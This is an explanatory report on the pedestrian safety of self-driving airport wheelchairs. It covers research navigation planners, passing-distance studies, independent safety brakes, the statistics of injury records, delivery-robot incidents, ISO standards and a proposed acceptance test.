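*SAATT Nav* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair planner from Purdue University that uses a large language model to guess what pedestrians will do. The researchers tested it in simulation. The model receives the positions and movements of the wheelchair and the people around it, then produces up to eight hypotheses. Each labels every pedestrian as yielding, rushing or continuing at a constant velocity, and gives a reason in words.

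The software then simulates the next three seconds under each hypothesis and scores it:

score = 10 × progress + 20 × safety − 50 × collision steps − 100 × intrusion

Progress is the share of the remaining distance the chair covers. Safety is 1 if the chair stays at least 2 metres from everyone, and falls as the chair gets closer. Collision steps are the number of tenths of a second the chair spends in contact with somebody, and intrusion is 1 if the chair enters the space around people who are talking. The chair moves according to the hypothesis with the highest score.

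This score measures how well the trip would go if the hypothesis were true, not how likely the hypothesis is. If one hypothesis has a woman stopping for the chair and another has her rushing across, the first may score higher because the chair's trip would go better. The language model may leave out implausible hypotheses, but the scoring could still favour convenient predictions over more likely ones.

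The movement rules are also poorly suited to yielding. When the hypothesis is that a pedestrian will continue at a constant velocity, the chair keeps its normal speed of 1.5 m/s. When the hypothesis is that the pedestrian will slow down, the chair starts slowing early too, so both could end up stopping to let the other pass.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAATT Nav with three other planners in 360 runs, using 30 layouts of each of three scenarios. The first scenario had no pedestrians, the second had two people talking, and the third had one person crossing at 0.4 to 0.8 m/s. In both scenarios with people, SAATT Nav had the fewest collisions and the greatest minimum distance, but also the longest travel times. The paper reports these results as rankings, so the size of the safety advantage is unclear.

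One of the other planners was SAATT Nav without the language model. In the scenario with two people talking, this version also lacked the detour around groups, so the comparison shows that the detour helped. But a simple rule that detects two people standing close together might trigger the detour just as well. The crossing scenario is better evidence that predicting intentions helps, although the simulated pedestrian walked at about half the normal speed.

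A language model also takes time to answer. SAATT Nav waits at least 1.5 seconds between requests. In that time, a chair moving at 1.5 m/s travels 2.25 metres, and a pedestrian can easily change direction. Zhang and colleagues say the system needs faster processing before it can run on a real chair.

### The two hybrid planners

A related paper from the Northeastern team, *A Hybrid Path Planning Framework for Assistive Wheelchair Navigation* (Leblebicioğlu, Barume and Padır, October 2026), describes software that first finds a short route through several stops, such as the counters in a hospital cafeteria. Virtual forces pull the chair along this route and push it away from people. A local planner then finds a clear path in roughly the direction these forces give. The local planner uses either A\*, which searches a grid of squares, or RRT, which grows a tree of randomly chosen branches.

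The team ran ten simulated trials in each of two crowds. The RRT version had no collisions, while the A\* version averaged 2.8 collisions in the smaller crowd and 7.4 in the larger one. However, the software treated the wheelchair as a point with no width.

In November, the researchers improved both planners and gave the simulated chair a realistic shape. The RRT version still had no collisions when they treated the chair as a point. With the realistic shape, it averaged 14.3 collisions in a normal crowd and 17.0 in a denser one, compared with 19.0 and 25.3 for A\*. A buyer who sees zero collisions reported should ask how large the simulated chair was.

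These figures are useful for ranking the two planners, but they are weak evidence of a real chair's collision rate. The software counted one collision for every hundredth of a second of contact, so 14.3 collisions amount to about 0.14 seconds of contact. The simulated chair travelled at 30 m/s, about 108 km/h, and the pedestrians deliberately cornered it.

The team then tested both planners on the real chair, with laboratory members as pedestrians. Either four people walked back and forth across a small test area, or two walked at random while the other two tried to block the chair. The chair hit nobody. The November paper gives distances for eight runs with pedestrians, totalling about 159 metres, little more than half of one 300-metre trip to a gate. The researchers also acknowledge that people naturally move to avoid a collision, which may have helped.

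Neither version of the software determines who should go first. The improved RRT planner favours paths that don't cross in front of moving pedestrians, which may have an effect similar to yielding. But the November software also adds a sideways force that steers the chair around people in its way, because otherwise it would back off and wait. The chair waits only when it can't find a path. In October, the researchers had suggested waiting as a future option, for example when another wheelchair temporarily blocks the way.

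| System | Tested on | Pedestrians | Explicit right of way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAATT Nav | Simulation | None, two standing or one crossing | No |
| October hybrid planners | Simulation | Randomly moving crowds | No |
| November hybrid planners | Simulation and a real chair | Simulated crowds and four laboratory members | No |

Another option is to let the rider share control. *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a wheelchair that combines the rider's joystick movements with its own planned path. Twenty-one people without disabilities drove it along a narrow corridor and had significantly fewer collisions with shared control than when they steered alone or let the chair drive itself. An airport rider may be unable to use a joystick, but a large "let them pass" button could give some riders similar control.

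### Learning to keep right

Pedestrians often avoid having to decide who goes first by keeping to one side. Johnson and Kuipers' wheelchair learned this custom by watching people in buildings at the University of Michigan. The software divided the width of each corridor into equal strips and counted how often people walked in each one. It then added a cost for using the less popular strips:

social cost = k(1 − p)

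Here p is the proportion of people who used a strip, and k sets how strongly the chair follows them. This is the rule the text describes, but the printed equation divides by 1 − p instead. That would steer the chair towards the least popular strips, so it is presumably a misprint.

The researchers ran the chair among people who didn't know about the experiment, for about 90 minutes with the custom of keeping right and 90 minutes without it. On a scale from 0 at the left wall to 1 at the right, the chair's average position in corridors was 0.66 with the custom and 0.48 without it. The chair passed oncoming pedestrians on its left in 88.5 per cent of 61 encounters with the custom, compared with 59.5 per cent of 42 without it.

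Pedestrians also moved to the right, by about 15 to 20 centimetres on average. Johnson and Kuipers suggest that people could predict the chair more easily when it followed the custom. The average passing distance was nearly the same with the custom (0.52 metres) as without it (0.50 metres). An author stayed with the chair throughout to intervene if conditions became unsafe, so the trial doesn't show how the chair would perform unattended.

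An operator with fixed routes can get much of this benefit without any learning by drawing the routes on the side where people already walk, which may be the left in Japan or Britain. In a corridor 4 metres wide, a position of 0.66 puts the chair's centre about 1.4 metres from the right-hand wall. Keeping to one side doesn't help when paths cross at a right angle, so the chair still needs to yield there.

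### Passing distance and turning

When a chair passes someone, it has to leave enough room. In Yokozeki's *Study on the stress received from new transportation means* (2020), seven men in their twenties and thirties walked past a small stand-on vehicle on a mock pavement. The vehicle passed at 6 or 12 km/h, leaving a gap of 30, 60 or 90 centimetres, and the men rated the danger on a four-point scale.

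The average ratings were:

| Gap | 6 km/h | 12 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 60 cm | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 90 cm | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Even the highest rating meant only a slight sense of danger. Yokozeki concludes that a path about 2 metres wide would be comfortable at 6 km/h and one about 2.5 metres wide at 12 km/h. The result is encouraging for a wheelchair at 3.5 km/h, but a wheelchair is heavier than the 22 kg test vehicle. Yokozeki also warns that women and older people may feel more danger and need to be tested separately.

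But the men's stress, as estimated from their heart rates, tended to be higher at the lower speed. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. Yokozeki suspects that heart rate is a poor measure for such short encounters, since a slower vehicle takes longer to pass. Alternatively, people may find a slow vehicle beside them unpleasant even if they don't consider it dangerous. The study had only seven participants, too few to determine whether either explanation is right.

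In *Pedestrian's Avoidance Behavior Characteristics Against Autonomous Personal Mobility Vehicles for Smooth Avoidance*, Harada, Yoshitake and Shino (2024) found that the turning rate of a self-driving personal mobility vehicle affected how far pedestrians moved aside and how well they tolerated its behaviour. They conclude that controlling the turning rate could let pedestrians and vehicles pass each other in less space.

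A pedestrian can probably see a sharp turn sooner than a gradual one and may therefore move aside less. A chair moving at 2.2 mph and turning at 0.2 radians per second has moved only 10 centimetres sideways after one second and points 11 degrees away from its original direction. At 0.5 radians per second, it has moved 24 centimetres and points 29 degrees away. But a sharp turn close to someone could startle them, so the chair should turn while they are still several metres away.

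The rider has to be comfortable with the turn too. In *Pedestrian Avoidance Method Considering Passenger Comfort for Autonomous Personal Mobility Vehicles*, Yoshitake, Isono and Shino (2023) measured how different avoidance paths and pedestrian movements affected passengers, then used the results to design a planner. The planner produced comfortable paths in a simulation and an experiment with participants. In the formula above, D covers only braking, so a planner that steers around people needs another term for turning.

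### Showing the choice

Slowing early is often the clearest signal that a chair will wait. *Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, a page from the robotics research laboratory NAVER LABS Europe, reports that people could often tell from a robot's position and movement whether it would yield or go first. When the robot was going first, however, its position was not always enough, and people expected clearer communication.

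A device can signal a turn or a stop with lights, but people have to learn what the lights mean. Speech is easier to understand if the listener knows the language. A blind pedestrian who hears "I am stopping" would know that they can keep walking, which a beep would not make clear.

A chair can also project its intended path onto the floor. Zhang and colleagues summarise tests of Shared eHMI, another team's system that projects a wheelchair's direction with a short description. Riders and pedestrians both reported feeling safer and more comfortable, and trusted the chair more. These are opinions, and the projection may not reduce collisions. It can also fade in bright sunlight or be hidden by people's feet in a crowd, and blind people can't see it.

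A wrong signal is harmful. A planner that recalculates 20 times a second could switch repeatedly between waiting and going first, and the projected path would flicker. The chair should keep to its choice unless the alternative becomes much better or somebody is in danger. Once it has signalled that it will wait, it should let the person finish crossing, even if they slow down.

SAATT Nav also shows the rider a written explanation of its movements, which could reassure someone whose chair has stopped for no obvious reason. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the messages with riders, and the text doesn't help pedestrians who can't see the screen.

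### A&K Robotics' Cruz

A&K Robotics, a Vancouver company, makes an airport vehicle called Cruz that it says can navigate crowds. According to BetaKit's *A&K Robotics closes $8-million Series A round*, Cruz uses cameras, sonar and lidar, and its software continually adapts to crowd behaviour. Cruz also has heat sensors, which could help it tell people from luggage.

Koetsier writes in *This Self-Driving Pod Wants To Replace The Airport Wheelchair (And Much More)* that typical robots are slow because they constantly yield, whereas the Cruz pod moves with the crowd. The pod can also direct a spoken message at the one person who needs to adjust. This spares everyone else the noise, but it relies on the pedestrian to give way, and a deaf person won't hear it.

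The Robot Report says that A&K tested Cruz at Atlanta's airport before announcing a trial in Vancouver. The published accounts describe Cruz's sensors and abilities but don't report how often it yields, brakes for a pedestrian or asks someone to move. An airport could ask A&K for those three counts from a busy hour and compare them with counts for a chair that only brakes for obstacles.

### People who take advantage of a chair that waits

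If people learn that a chair always waits, some may walk in front of it whenever it suits them, even if they mean no harm. A traveler in a hurry saves a few seconds by doing this, but repeated stops could make the rider miss a flight. Children may also make the chair stop for fun.

In one run of the Northeastern tests, a pedestrian blocked the chair near its first stop. The chair went on to another point and then came back, so the whole trip was about 4 metres longer than with the other planner. The pedestrians had been told to get in the way, so this doesn't show how often passengers would do it. To find out, researchers would have to watch the same regular users of a building over several weeks.

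To keep the chair from waiting forever, the planner could reduce the priority weight from 3 to 1 after 20 seconds of waiting. In the earlier example, the chair would then go first at the next similar gap. It should still wait for children and people who have difficulty moving, and it should never go faster or come closer to people because it has been waiting. If a crowd keeps blocking the way, the chair can call a member of staff.

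### Keeping a simple brake beneath the planner

Planners that learn from data are hard to certify because no one can test them in every situation. A language model adds another difficulty when its answers vary, as SAATT Nav's are set to do, because it may treat the same scene differently each time. Johnson and Kuipers' learned custom is much easier to inspect because an engineer can print the count for every strip of the corridor.

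Road-style testing can help with common situations. If a chair has no failures in 30,000 independent encounters, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below about one in 10,000. By the earlier estimate, a fleet as large as Haneda's could have that many encounters in under two days. But the result may no longer apply if a software update changes the chair's behaviour, and even a long test may not include rare situations, such as a child running after a ball.

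The common answer is to put a simple brake beneath the planner. The planner requests a speed, the brake sets a limit from the free distance ahead, using the earlier formula, and the chair uses the lower of the two:

speed = min(planner's speed, brake's limit)

If the planner wrongly predicts that a man will step aside and commands 0.98 m/s when only half a metre is free, the brake limits the chair to 0.74 m/s. This limit doesn't depend on the planner's prediction, so a certifier can test the brake thoroughly without understanding the neural network or language model in the planner.

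A safety brake works only if the planner can't switch it off or change its limits. The brake should also have its own sensors and computer. If the brake and the planner depend on the same lidar, a pane of glass that the lidar misses can make both fail.

The brake makes a bad prediction less dangerous, but the pedestrian still has to cope with a chair that comes too close and stops abruptly.

The two layers can also interfere with each other. A planner might steer around somebody at a comfortable distance, but the protective zone could swing over that person as the chair turns and trigger the brake. The chair would then stop halfway through the manoeuvre, possibly across other people's paths. The Northeastern researchers switched off their chair's built-in collision avoidance to test the planners alone. The tests need to be repeated with both layers running before a chair like theirs carries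 passengers.

An operator can also judge the planner by how often the brake has to stop the chair for somebody walking across its route. These stops should be rare if the planner yields well. Staff can count them per 1,000 encounters before and after each software update. They should also check trip times, because a planner could lower the count by making the chair wait for everyone.

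## Judging the safety record and the standards

An operator can't count brake stops until the chairs are running, so a buyer has to rely on the supplier's past record and any standards the chair meets. WHILL has the largest published record for robotic wheelchairs, with more than 1,000,000 rides and no injury claims. That record limits how dangerous the service can be, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

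### What a million rides can show

Suppose every ride has the same probability p of leading to an injury claim, and no ride affects another. The probability that n rides produce no claims is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, a million rides without a claim give an upper bound of three claims per million rides, or about one in 333,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no claims in a million rides would have been less than 5 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but a million rides are too few to show it.

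A first claim would raise the bound by only a little over half. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one claim and 6.3 after two, so one claim in a million rides would give a bound of 4.7 per million.

Shorter records give much looser bounds. According to Silk, Envoy's chairs in Miami and Los Angeles had completed approximately 50,000 missions without a safety incident. That gives a bound of 60 per million missions. The four chairs that Falconer described at Zurich would complete about 13,000 rides a year if they were as busy as Haneda's. A year without an injury would then give a bound of about 230 per million rides, and reaching a million rides would take 76 years. Operators of a new site can't wait for injuries to judge whether it is safe, so they have to measure events that happen more often.

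The calculation also treats rides as independent, although all the rides at one airport share a map, routes and staff habits. An airport considering the service might do better to count airports rather than rides. If none of the 26 airports on WHILL's list has produced a claim, the same method gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/26), or about 11 per cent, on the chance that a similar airport would have a claim over a similar period. This bound still assumes that the first 26 airports are typical, but airports with wide, level concourses were probably more willing to start.

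A low overall claim rate can hide a high rate at one site. For example, an airport with a risk of 50 claims per million rides would have one claim on average after 20,000 rides, but there is a 37 per cent chance that it would have none.

Whether three per million is a good result depends on how often people get hurt when an attendant pushes the chair. An airport can estimate this from its own claims. If its attendant service had five claims per million trips, a robotic service with the same risk would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of completing a million trips without a claim. If the attendant service had one per million, that chance would be 37 per cent, and the robotic record would not be evidence of an improvement.

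### What the claims count leaves out

Many injuries never lead to a claim. Someone with a bruised shin and a flight to catch may simply limp to the gate. If a fraction f of injuries leads to a claim, the upper bound on injuries is:

3/(n × f)

If one injury in ten leads to a claim, the bound rises to 30 injuries per million rides. At Haneda, which has about 120,000 rides a year, that would be up to 3.6 injuries a year. An injured person may also claim against the airport or airline, so a buyer should ask whether WHILL's count includes those claims.

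Claims can also arrive late. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026) reported in July 2026 on a new lawsuit over a delivery-robot collision in September 2023. If half of WHILL's rides were recent, and only half the eventual claims from those rides had arrived, the record would be equivalent to 750,000 rides with all claims in, and the bound would be four per million.

Companies also choose which incidents to count. After a Serve Robotics robot shattered a Chicago bus shelter, the company said that its robots had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident", according to the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee*. The company evidently didn't count the shattered shelter as a serious incident. Envoy's "safety incident" might be broader or narrower than an injury claim, so nobody can compare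 its record with WHILL's until both companies define their terms.

Contacts without injury and near misses are common enough to be useful for judging safety. If one ride in 500 includes a near miss, four chairs making a combined 36 rides a day will have about two near misses a month, which staff could investigate long before the first injury.

A count of claims also leaves out pedestrians who avoid the chair. If the woman with the suitcase in the earlier example stops to let the chair pass, the ride counts as safe. WHILL could report a million rides without a claim even if someone had to stop for the chair on every ride.

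The safety record also reflects help from people around the chair. At Winnipeg's airport, a WHILL representative was stationed to help passengers and deal with technical problems (Airport Improvement, 2023). An airport that runs the same chairs without a representative can't assume it will get the same result. *Human Interactions with Autonomous Mobile Robots in Public Spaces* (Karakaya, Camara and Perinpanayagam, 2025), a review of 46 studies, describes passers-by pushing stuck delivery robots and clearing obstacles for them. An airport passenger who does this for a wheelchair may prevent a problem without staff finding out.

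Much of the missing information probably exists. WHILL offers to track performance measures with each site's manager, and its software collects usage data. A buyer could ask for these figures from two or three existing sites, including the one with the most interventions.

### Reported collisions involving robotic wheelchairs

Searches of English-language news find no report of a robotic wheelchair hitting a pedestrian, but they do find one complaint about a sudden stop. Bjella (2026), in *Grandma Tries Out New AI-Controlled Wheelchair In Chicago’s O’Hare Airport*, describes a woman's video of the chair stopping. According to the headline, the problem occurred within the first 20 seconds. The brake may have worked correctly or responded to a false alarm. The chair's record of what triggered the stop could show which.

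The lack of reported collisions is only weak evidence that there have been none, because few newspapers would cover a minor injury such as a bruised ankle in a terminal. WHILL's longest-running service is in Tokyo, where any news coverage of a minor collision would be in Japanese.

Self-driving cars face stricter reporting rules. A US federal order requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads, including some that their vehicles didn't cause. *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, describes one such crash in Miami Beach in July 2026. Another car hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo vehicle. Waymo reported the crash because the cyclist went to hospital.

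Federal investigators can also publish their own account. After a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the NTSB released preliminary information on 3 March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The road-crash order doesn't cover a wheelchair inside a terminal, but an airport can put a similar rule in its contract, requiring the supplier to report every event after which somebody needs medical treatment, whoever was at fault.

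### What has gone wrong with delivery robots

Delivery robots have had more reported collisions than self-driving airport wheelchairs. They travel outdoors, cross roads and share space with bicycles, while an airport chair stays on a level floor. Many are also faster. Avride lists a top speed of 5 mph for its robots, more than twice that of WHILL's chair. A 54 kg robot, the heaviest Washington State allows when empty, has about 135 joules of kinetic energy at that speed, compared with 68 for the loaded wheelchair at 2.2 mph. But a delivery robot can brake at full force because it has no rider to throw from a seat.

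These differences, and the lack of data on distances travelled, make it impossible to calculate an accident rate for wheelchairs from the collisions. The collisions are more useful as examples of failures to test for.

On 22 September 2023, a Starship robot collided with a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. According to the police report, as quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, the robot abruptly changed direction and knocked her over. It started to leave, then reversed towards her again while she was still on the ground. The report adds that a Starship employee asked for her details so that he could offer insurance information and promotional codes.

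Her lawsuit goes further than the police report, alleging permanent injuries, a defective driving system and a failure to yield, according to Fox 10 Phoenix. It also alleges that an unnamed remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot backwards into her path. No court had ruled on these allegations when the suit was reported, and the news accounts include no explanation from Starship of why the robot reversed.

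If the police account is right, the robot moved backwards without making sure the space was clear, and moved again after hitting somebody. WHILL's chair has rear sensors and can turn on the spot, so a tester should check what happens when somebody walks close behind it.

**Entering a cyclist's path.** Conor Shannon was cycling home in Jersey City on 22 October 2025 when, he says, an Avride robot suddenly entered the bicycle lane. He went over the handlebars and suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. He also says the robot started to drive away, but a bystander blocked it. Avride acknowledged the incident but wouldn't discuss it because of the legal dispute. The company said its fleet follows traffic laws, and its website says collisions with people are "out of the question", according to the Miami Herald. Shannon's lawyer had not yet filed the planned lawsuit as of mid-May 2026.

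If Shannon's account is correct, the robot failed to yield, and better obstacle braking might not have helped. A cyclist travelling at 5 m/s who takes a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop. A robot that enters the lane 5 metres ahead would still be in the cyclist's way even if it braked perfectly. The same could happen in an airport terminal when a robotic wheelchair pulls out in front of a passenger running for a flight.

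**Blocking people who use wheelchairs or scooters.** In September 2025, a delivery robot collided with a person on a mobility scooter. Scooter users can't sidestep, so testing a robotic wheelchair only with people on foot is not enough. The test should also include meeting an ordinary wheelchair and a scooter in the narrowest part of its route.

In Pittsburgh in 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, said that a Starship robot waiting on a kerb ramp had kept her from getting off the road. The University of Pittsburgh paused the robots' trial. Nobody was hurt, so the event would not appear in a count of injuries. The incident suggests that the places where a device waits need as much attention as the places where it drives. An airport chair could cause the same problem by waiting at a lift door or the bottom of a ramp.

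A robot can injure people without touching them. On 26 October 2026, a Starship robot entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, and the bus hit the robot. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship's head of operations blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights for confusing the robot's sensors, according to *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026).

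The bus company said the robot left before the police arrived. But Starship said its data showed that the robot stayed at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. Two days after the crash, Daily Baltic reported that police still had to establish the facts.

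The nearest airport equivalent would be an electric passenger cart braking for a robotic wheelchair, or someone with a heavy trolley swerving around the chair and falling. An operator who counts only people the chair touches would miss both. Counting only injuries would also have missed an earlier collision in Tallinn, in April 2020, when a delivery robot hit the wheel of a bus and nobody was hurt. Such events can give early warning if they are recorded.

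### The ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has three sets of documents that might apply to a robotic wheelchair, but none is a ready-made test of whether the chair is safe among pedestrians in an airport.

ISO 13482:2014 is the safety standard that comes closest to covering these devices. It applies to personal care robots, including those that carry people. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* argues that the standard fails to protect pedestrians and bystanders because it implicitly treats public places as having the same hazards as homes or offices. The paper names three differences: crowds, social norms such as how much distance people keep, and misbehaviour.

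All three affect a wheelchair in a terminal. As an example of misbehaviour, Karakaya and colleagues describe a study in which people obstructed, bullied and sometimes vandalised an indoor cleaning robot.

The standard already requires manufacturers to assess risks, and a competent assessment would include bystanders, but each manufacturer decides how much protection bystanders need. One company might test its device with a person crossing its path at 1.4 m/s, while another uses only a stationary dummy. Both could claim to follow the standard, and a buyer would have trouble comparing their devices.

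The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was in final approval in mid-2026. It extends the scope to professional and commercial service robots, which suits an airport better. It covers the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, and adds information on functional safety, meaning the reliability of the systems that prevent harm. The published summary doesn't mention crowds or right of way. Before naming the standard in a contract, a buyer should check which edition is in force and which one the supplier's certificate refers to.

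ISO 22737, published in 2021, covers low-speed automated driving on predefined routes. It mainly suits vehicles such as driverless shuttles and allows speeds up to 32 km/h, about nine times that of WHILL's chair, though a wheelchair on "virtual railways" also seems to fit the description. The standard's most useful idea for an airport is the operational design domain, a written list of the conditions in which the system may run. For a wheelchair, the list could include the permitted floors, slopes, lighting and crowd density, so that staff would know when to take the chairs out of service.

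ISO 4448 covers robots in public areas. Its first part, *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 1* (2024), includes machines that carry people close to bystanders. It is a 24-page technical report that gives an overview, so a supplier can't be certified as meeting it.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 3* could eventually be more useful. It covers how a robot anticipates medium-distance risks during a trip and how to measure its situational awareness. This is much closer to yielding than a test of emergency braking is. In mid-2026, however, it was still only a working group's draft.

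| Document | Main subject | Status in mid-2026 | Gap for an airport wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Published, with a replacement in final approval | Few specific protections for bystanders, according to its critics |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots | In final approval | Excludes medical applications |
| ISO 22737:2021 | Low-speed driving on predefined routes | Published | Suits shuttles better than chairs in a terminal |
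| ISO 4448, Part 1 | Overview of robots in public areas | Published in 2024 | Offers no certificate |
| ISO 4448, Part 3 | Anticipating risks during a trip | Early draft | Not ready for use |

### When the chair is a medical device

ISO 13482, the main robot standard, may not cover a robotic wheelchair. The 2014 edition excludes robots that are medical devices, and ISO says the revision is not intended for medical applications. Coverage can therefore depend on whether the chair is legally classed as a medical device, even though the danger to pedestrians is the same either way.

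Whether a robotic wheelchair counts as a medical device depends largely on what its manufacturer intends it for. EU law counts a product as a medical device if, among other things, its maker intends it to compensate for a disability. The US definition of a powered wheelchair refers to people "restricted to a sitting position". An airport passenger who has to walk from the gate to the aircraft doesn't obviously fit that description. A company might therefore sell one chair as a medical device for daily use and offer nearly the same chair to airports as a passenger service.

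If the chair is a medical device, the manufacturer would normally use wheelchair standards such as the ISO 7176 series, which covers areas including stability and braking. These standards were developed around chairs that the occupant or a helper steers. A self-driving chair could stop well on a slope and still drive in front of a blind pedestrian. The manufacturer has to consider that danger in its own risk assessment, which the buyer may never see.

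The simplest solution is for the buyer to ask for both kinds of test. An exclusion in ISO 13482 limits the standard's scope, but a manufacturer can still use its methods. The buyer should get a written statement of the chair's medical-device status in each country and a list of the standards the supplier used for the self-driving functions.

In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the Food and Drug Administration publishes many of these reports in a searchable database. A buyer can look up the chair's maker and model there. Finding no reports is reassuring only if the chair is a medical device, since otherwise the maker may have had no duty to report.

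### A short acceptance test

No standard is enough to establish that the service is safe, so an airport needs to run its own test before opening it. The test below takes a few days and uses the actual route. The pass marks are proposals, which an airport can tighten once it has its own results.

| Scenario | Runs | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chair approaches a suitcase, a white cane and a child-sized dummy | 100 each | Gap after stopping | At least 10 cm every time |
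| A soft dummy steps out from behind a pillar, 70 cm ahead | 60 | Speed at contact | No more than 0.5 m/s |
| An adult who would arrive first crosses at 1.4 m/s | 60 | Whether the adult could keep the same pace | At least 57 runs, with no contact in any |
| The chair passes a suitcase, then a person in the same spot | 20 each | Passing distance | Wider for the person on average |
| Somebody with a walking frame moves ahead at 0.6 m/s | 20 | Following distance and restarts | At least 1 m, with no repeated stopping and starting |
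| A soft dummy moves close behind a turning or reversing chair | 60 | Contact | None |
| A soft dummy touches the chair and then moves away | 20 | Whether the chair restarts | Never, until staff release it |
| A person stops in the protective zone to let the chair pass | 20 | Movement and time to call for help | No movement towards the person, and a call within 20 seconds |
| The chair waits at each of its stopping places | Every place | Free width beside it | At least 90 cm, with doors and ramps clear |

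Staff should run the first scenario on the steepest downhill part of the route, with the seat loaded to the maximum permitted rider weight. For the crossing, they can use the earlier example, in which the pedestrian is 2.8 metres from the meeting point when the front of the chair is 2.2 metres from it. They should test with a dummy on a trolley first, and with a person only after the chair has yielded reliably. The dummy needs a realistic shape and ordinary clothes, because a neural network trained on people may not recognise a foam block as a person.

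Comparing how the chair passes a suitcase and a person tests whether it distinguishes between them. Karakaya and colleagues advise that robots should keep slightly further from people than from objects. A chair that leaves the same gap for both may be unable to tell them apart, or may not use the information. Staff should run the test on a wide part of the route so that the chair has room to move over.

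The number of runs comes from the rule of three. If there are no failures in 60 runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in that scenario is below about 5 per cent. With three failures, the upper bound is about 13 per cent. A rate that high may be acceptable when the failure makes somebody slow down, but it would be far too high for collisions. Sixty runs at two minutes each take two hours.

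A supplier that knows the exact test positions in advance can tune the chair to pass, so the tester should vary the starting points and walking speeds on the day. The tester should also repeat the critical scenarios after every major software update.

Scripted tests also leave out how people behave without instructions, so the second stage should take place during normal hours. This is practical, since in the studies Karakaya and colleagues reviewed, about 80 per cent of the real-world experiments with a physical robot involved members of the public who had been given no instructions. Staff should stay close enough to stop the chair during this stage.

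To measure yielding, two observers can watch the same video of a busy crossing and separately count how often the pedestrian or the robotic wheelchair adjusts first. They should do the same for ordinary wheelchairs pushed by attendants. If pedestrians adjust first in 40 per cent of encounters with attended chairs, they should do so in no more than 40 per cent of encounters with robotic chairs. With 200 encounters, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

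Encounters with the people who find it hardest to step aside should be counted separately and held to the same pass mark. Collecting enough of these encounters may take several weeks. The comparison will be too lenient if an attendant habitually pushes through crowds, so the airport should choose attendants it would be happy for the others to copy.

### What the operator should publish

After the service opens, the operator should publish figures for each site every month or quarter, including the months when nothing goes wrong. A useful record would contain:

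| Item | What to count |
|---|---|
| Use | Occupied rides, empty trips and distance, each given separately |
| Injuries | Anyone who needs first aid or more, including people the chair never touched |
| Claims | Claims against the supplier, airport or airline, by the date of the event |
| Contacts | Every touch involving a person, a cane or luggage that somebody is holding |
| Abrupt stops | The total, the triggers and any near misses that staff confirm on video |
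| Interventions | Every rescue, push or stop by staff, and any known help from passers-by |
| Yielding | The share of sampled crossings where the pedestrian adjusted first, by group |
| Requests | How often the chair asked somebody to move |
| Changes | New software, maps and protective-zone settings, with dates |

Safety reports should give the upper bound of each rate alongside the rate itself. Two contacts in 30,000 rides is a rate of 67 per million, but the 95 per cent upper bound is about 210 per million. Publishing both figures would help readers see whether a difference between two airports could easily be due to chance.

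The airport should also keep its own copy of the sensor and driving logs for any serious event. In the Tallinn dispute, the data about where the robot went came from Starship, the company whose conduct was in question.
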